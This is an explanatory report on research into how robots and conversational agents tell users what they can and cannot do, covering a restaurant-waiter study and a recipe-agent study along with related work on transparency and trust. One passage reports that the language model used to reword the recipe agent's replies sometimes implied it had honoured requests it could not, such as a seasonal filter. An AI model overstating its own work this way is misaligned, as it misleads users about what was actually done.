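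The Social Interaction Cloud wiki describes the framework as easy to use and shows how to make NAO say "Hello world!" in a few lines of code. The students' notes on who did what suggest a slower start. One student spent the first week getting NAO running and learning how it worked, and another spent two weeks setting up Python and trying ways to control the robot. Some of that time was ordinary learning, and the group finished a working system within the course. One member also connected SIC to OpenAI's models before the team switched to Llama, which fits the claim that developers can swap one service for another.

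Hindriks wrote the scripts for Temi, a robot that worked in ten Dutch shops, according to Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *The added value of social robots in retail*. Verhagen, van de Sanden and colleagues (2025) report in *Sociale robots in de winkel* ("Social robots in the shop") that Temi helped 6,009 customers over six weeks in each shop. The 974 who filled in a questionnaire gave it an average of 3.55 out of 5 for overall satisfaction. These ratings are not evidence about SIC, because the trial used only the robot's standard functions, according to Vakcentrum's *Ik ben Temi* ("I am Temi"), and Temi is not on SIC's list of devices.

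## Telling users what an agent can do

Capability communication is when an agent tells its user, during the conversation, what it can and cannot do. Merle Reimann was first author of two experiments on it, both published in 2025. She studied it for her doctorate at VU Amsterdam and is now a postdoctoral researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden, according to Talking Robotics' *Merle Mirjam Reimann*.

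### What transparency means here

In these experiments, an agent is transparent if its users come to know its real abilities, so that their mental model (their beliefs about what the agent can do and how it will behave) is accurate.

A recipe agent communicates a capability when it says it can filter by cooking time. It explains a decision when it says it suggested lentil soup because the user is vegetarian. If it says it is a computer program, it discloses that it is a machine, which tells the user very little about what it can do with recipes. Researchers classify these kinds of statements differently. In *Should robots display what they hear?*, Rudaz and Licoppe (2025) separate transparency, which concerns what a robot is doing, from explainability, which concerns why. Reimann and her colleagues treat capability communication as one way for a robot to explain itself.

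In *Transparent Conversational Agents*, Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues (2025) set out to prevent two errors that Nicole Yankelovich described in 1996. Users may overestimate an agent, for example by asking a recipe agent to suggest a wine when it can't. That usually causes a misunderstanding and can end the conversation. Users may also overlook abilities the agent has. Someone who adds onion, garlic and chilli in three separate turns will still get a recipe, but could have named all three in one sentence.

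A chatbot on a screen can prevent both errors with buttons and menus. An agent that only speaks has to use conversation time to describe itself, so it matters what it mentions and when.

Transparency can also mean showing what happens inside a system. *NeuroWise* (Tang, Mo and colleagues, 2026), which Hindriks co-wrote, describes a "glass-box" program in which non-autistic people practise talking to Alex, a simulated autistic partner. A bar shows Alex's stress level, and an interpreter explains what Alex may be feeling. In a trial with 30 people, those who saw these displays became less inclined to blame autistic people for failed communication, while the comparison group became slightly more inclined to do so. But the displays show a fictional character's inner state, not how far users should rely on the software, which calculates the stress with a language model and fixed rules. A user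 could understand Alex well and still overestimate how closely Alex resembles a real autistic person. Tang and colleagues want autistic collaborators to help ensure that the explanations reflect lived experience.

### The restaurant study

Reimann and colleagues set up a fictional restaurant in a kitchen laboratory at KTH and recruited 120 people as guests. The waiter was ARI, a humanoid robot 1.6 metres tall, which seated guests and took their orders without human control. Each guest had three conversations with it. In the first, they acted as they would in any restaurant. In the second, they imagined being very hungry after a stressful day. In the third, they ordered for themselves and two friends who were running late, one vegan and one gluten-intolerant. The researchers excluded six people from the analysis because of technical problems and one because of an incomplete questionnaire,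 which left 113.

Google's Dialogflow recognised the guests' speech and sorted it into intents, and GPT-4 wrote the robot's replies. Each guest met only one version of the robot:

- The baseline robot apologised when it detected a problem and then carried on, as many commercial systems do.
- The reactive robot responded to a problem by saying what it had understood and what it had expected.
- The proactive robot described its abilities and limits before it started the task.

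Suppose the robot asks how many people are in the party and hears "Mirchi". The baseline robot says it didn't catch that and asks again. The reactive robot adds that its speech recognition failed and that it understood "Mirchi". The proactive robot responds like the baseline, but it has already warned the guest that it may have trouble understanding and asked them to repeat themselves if it does. In the sample dialogue, its introduction also says that it will seat the guest and take the order, can help with small questions, and works best if the guest keeps to the flow of the conversation.

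| | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 40 | 36 | 37 |
| Not familiar with social robots at all | 11 | 13 | 3 |
| Enjoyment (out of 5) | 3.34 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
| Willingness to use again (out of 5) | 3.48 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
| Ease of use (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Trust in performance (out of 7) | 4.59 | 4.74 | 4.83 |
| Words per utterance, first conversation | 3.92 | 3.89 | 4.63 |
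| Words per utterance, third conversation | 6.92 | 7.51 | 8.15 |
| One-word utterances | 10.6% | 13.3% | 7.7% |

The ratings come from the questionnaire after the first conversation. Reimann and colleagues reported that guests enjoyed the proactive robot significantly more than the baseline and were more willing to use it again. They found no significant difference in ease of use or trust, so there was no evidence that admitting its limits reduced trust in the robot. The reactive robot did not differ significantly from either of the others.

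The accepted version of the paper mistakenly gives an F value of 1.48 with p below 0.05 for willingness. F compares the difference between groups with the variation inside them, and with 77 people in two groups it must reach about 4 to be significant at that level. Recalculating F from the means, standard deviations and group sizes gives about 10.0 for enjoyment and 5.3 for willingness. The enjoyment result is sound, but the willingness result is borderline after correction for testing four measures. The printed F values closely match a comparison of the proactive robot with the reactive one, so they may come from the wrong pair of groups.

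The groups also differed in experience. Eleven baseline guests had no familiarity with social robots, compared with three in the proactive group. In the proactive group, ratings at first rose with experience, so the shortage of newcomers may have raised its average. That shortage is unlikely to explain the whole gap in enjoyment. If the proactive group had contained the same share of newcomers as the baseline, those newcomers would have had to rate the robot about three points lower than everyone else, on a five-point scale, to remove the gap. A much smaller effect of inexperience could overturn the result for willingness.

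### How guests talked to the waiter

Guests of the proactive robot used more words per utterance in all three conversations. Direct demands for food made up 15% of their utterances, compared with 20% in the baseline group, and 14% of their utterances gave the robot information, compared with 8%. One baseline guest said "Pizza", while a guest of the proactive robot explained that a friend was vegan and gluten-free and asked what was available. Reimann and colleagues interpret these differences as a more conversational style and a sign that guests were confident the robot could handle it.

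That is plausible, though slightly surprising, because the robot had recommended keeping to the flow of the conversation. But its introduction in the sample dialogue is also about four times as long as the baseline's greeting, so guests may have copied its style without learning anything about its abilities. Adding a fourth robot that opened with an equally long speech about the menu could distinguish between the two explanations.

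The videos give more direct evidence that guests learned how to deal with the robot. Reimann and colleagues checked ten randomly chosen conversations per version for moments when a guest started speaking before the robot was listening. They found eight such moments with the baseline robot, two with the reactive one and none with the proactive one. They also examined the five lowest-rated conversations for each version. When the robot failed to hear them, guests of the baseline version looked confused and waited, while guests of the proactive version knew to repeat themselves, though often with visible frustration. All five reactive conversations ended with the complete order, as did four of the proactive ones and two of the baseline ones. The samples are small, but the behaviour fits what the proactive robot had told its guests.

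The reactive robot was tested under harder conditions. In the random sample, it had seven serious misunderstandings and the baseline had three, and eight of the 11 guests who complained about speech recognition had met the reactive version. Its design also had a weakness, because the robot explained itself only after detecting a problem. If its microphone picked up nothing, the guest received no explanation.

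### The recipe-agent study

For the second experiment, Reimann and colleagues recruited 56 people to find a recipe with a spoken agent. They excluded four because of technical problems and analysed data from the other 52. Each person had three conversations, either with a basic agent or with one that communicated its capabilities.

Both agents used conversation patterns to choose each move and a standard sentence for it, much as SUPPLE does. They then sent the sentence and the conversation history to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, with instructions to make the wording more natural without inventing anything.

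When the basic agent failed to understand, it said so and asked the user to repeat. The other agent gave more information in four situations:

- If it recognised an intent that did not fit the current point in the conversation, it said what it had understood and what it had expected.
- If it recognised no intent, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new reply based on the user's words and a list of the agent's abilities.
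- If the user asked what it could do, it adapted its answer to the conversation so far.
- If the user added three ingredients one at a time, it mentioned once that they could give several together.

In one conversation, a user asked for pasta, a vegetarian dish and cheese in separate turns. The agent pointed out that the user could specify several preferences at once. The user then asked for a tomato-based sauce with basil, but the agent had no recipe that met all the requirements. The agent's advice was accurate and the user applied it immediately, but the user still had to drop a preference to get any results.

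### Measuring what users know

After each conversation, participants judged whether the agent had each of six abilities, four of which were real. Reimann and colleagues had chosen the six after an online survey of 50 people, to include both abilities people expected and others they found less likely. Participants could answer that they knew or thought the agent had the ability, that they knew or thought it did not, or that they did not know.

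A correct judgement adds one point to the alignment score, a wrong one subtracts a point and "I do not know" counts as zero:

```
alignment score = correct judgements - wrong judgements
```

Suppose a participant recognises three of the agent's four real abilities and answers "I do not know" about the fourth. Of the two abilities the agent lacks, they reject one but believe it has the other. With four right answers, one wrong and one unknown, they score 4 − 1 + 0 = 3, on a scale from −6 to 6.

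| Conversation | Score, basic agent | Score, capability communication | "I do not know", basic agent | "I do not know", capability communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.65 | 2.38 | 37 | 26 |
| Second | 3.00 | 2.46 | 28 | 20 |
| Third | 3.69 | 3.73 | 16 | 13 |

Both groups improved significantly with practice, but the difference between them was never significant. Users of the more informative agent also did not rate the conversation significantly better. Across both groups, people with a more accurate mental model gave slightly higher ratings, but accuracy accounted for only about 9% of the variation in ratings.

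The score is a crude measure. A participant who gave three correct answers and three of "I do not know" would also score 3, without overestimating the agent. Someone who believed the agent could do everything on the list would score 2, and the averages after the first conversation were only a little higher.

The clearest effect was on behaviour. People who heard about the agent's abilities used 5.61 words per utterance, significantly more than the 4.80 in the basic group. They also needed fewer requests on average, 13.92 against 17.29, though not significantly fewer. Reimann and colleagues concluded that these users communicated more efficiently, and suggested that people might pick up an ability without realising it.

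A simpler explanation for the longer utterances is that the agent told some users they could combine preferences, and following that advice produces longer sentences. The researchers chose their six questions from an original list of 22 abilities that did not include combining preferences, so users could have learned exactly what the agent taught them without raising their scores.

Participants' comments also show that practice teaches users less about what an agent can't do than about what it can. When they had already encountered an ability, they said they knew the agent had it in 70% of cases. For abilities it lacked, the most common answer was "I do not know". One participant asked the agent to read a recipe aloud and got no result, but thought it might have misheard. Because a failure can have several causes, it is weaker evidence that an ability is missing than a success is that one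 exists. Telling users about missing abilities should therefore help more than telling them about those they will soon discover anyway.

The rewording sometimes made the agent sound more capable than it was. If a user asked for a winter recipe with carrots, the agent could filter by carrots but not by season. GPT-4o-mini might still mention winter in its reply, as if the agent had followed the whole request. Some participants' comments show that filtering by season was one of the abilities on the questionnaire, so this fault could have lowered the scores directly. Instructing the model to invent nothing did not prevent the fault, because the word "winter" came from the user.

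### Why the results differ

Timing is the most likely reason. The recipe agent, much like the reactive waiter, explained itself mainly after a problem, and neither was rated significantly better than its baseline. Only the waiter that began with an explanation was. An introduction also reaches every user, while users whose conversations go smoothly get little from explanations tied to problems. However, neither study isolates the effect of timing, because the proactive waiter also gave different information from the reactive one.

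The robot's body may also matter. A human-shaped waiter can lead people to expect human abilities, so it has more expectations to correct. The recipe agent had no body, but both versions displayed matching recipes on a screen, so users could see some of what it was doing. The tasks also differed. Most people know how to order from a waiter and only need to find out whether a robot can handle the order, whereas people searching a recipe database have to learn which filters exist.

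The two studies are hard to compare directly because they measured different things. In the restaurant, Reimann and colleagues asked guests whether they felt they understood the robot's behaviour, but did not test what guests knew about its abilities. Their results show that people enjoyed a robot that introduced itself properly and that people spoke to it differently, but not that it was more transparent in the sense used here. The recipe study did test knowledge and found no advantage.

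The study was also too small to rule out a benefit. With about 26 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, or roughly one and a half points on the alignment score. Reimann and colleagues had planned for an effect half that size. They could easily have missed a modest benefit, although the basic group's slightly higher scores after the first two conversations do not suggest there was one.

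### When a robot shows what it heard

An explanation can also expose a problem that the user would not otherwise have noticed. In the restaurant, one guest asked the reactive robot to be quick, and the speech recogniser added the meaningless words "find 500". The robot promised to be quick, which answered the request, but then asked what "find 500" meant. Reimann and colleagues thought such moments might make users less satisfied by spoiling their impression that the conversation was going well.

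Rudaz and Licoppe, who are not in Hindriks's group, studied this effect with a Pepper robot that displayed its speech recogniser's output on its chest tablet. Eye tracking showed that as the conversation went on, people looked more at the tablet and less at the robot's head and gestures. In the two video fragments they analysed closely, participants first accepted something the robot did or said, then treated it as a mistake after reading the transcript, so even a handshake could come to count as a failure.

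People rarely have such a record of each other's hearing. In a noisy room, someone may return a greeting they did not hear, and if the reply fits, nobody notices. Rudaz and Licoppe argue that the transcript changed what participants meant by understanding. A suitable response had been enough before, but participants began to expect the robot to have registered the right words. Two fragments show that this can happen but not how often.

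Other research they review is mixed. People felt more comfortable with a medical robot, and trusted it more, when it announced movements such as coming closer. Kerstin Fischer, who worked on that study, later suggested that revealing a robot's real capabilities might hinder interaction, since human conversation runs smoothly partly because people leave some things implicit.

How much an agent reveals should depend on how serious a mistake would be. A misheard greeting needs no correction, but if a robot waiter misses the word "no" in "no gluten", the guest needs to know, even if that makes the exchange awkward. The robot could read back the dietary requirement without displaying every word it heard. Some guests in the restaurant study said that confirmations helped them.

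Mistakes could do more harm in mental health support, which the VU group also studies. In *Aligning Human-AI-Interaction Trust for Mental Health Support*, a survey co-written with Hindriks, Sun, Su and colleagues (2026) found that people in the field use "trustworthy" loosely. AI researchers often concentrate on technical qualities such as robustness and explainability, while therapists look for appropriate, empathetic responses and good long-term outcomes. Sun and colleagues propose a framework that covers trust from the side of the person, the AI and the interaction between them. A questionnaire on trust in performance, like the one in the restaurant, would capture only part of this. A distressed user might give a chatbot a high trust rating because they assume it will alert a doctor in an emergency, and if that assumption is wrong, the rating would be a warning sign.
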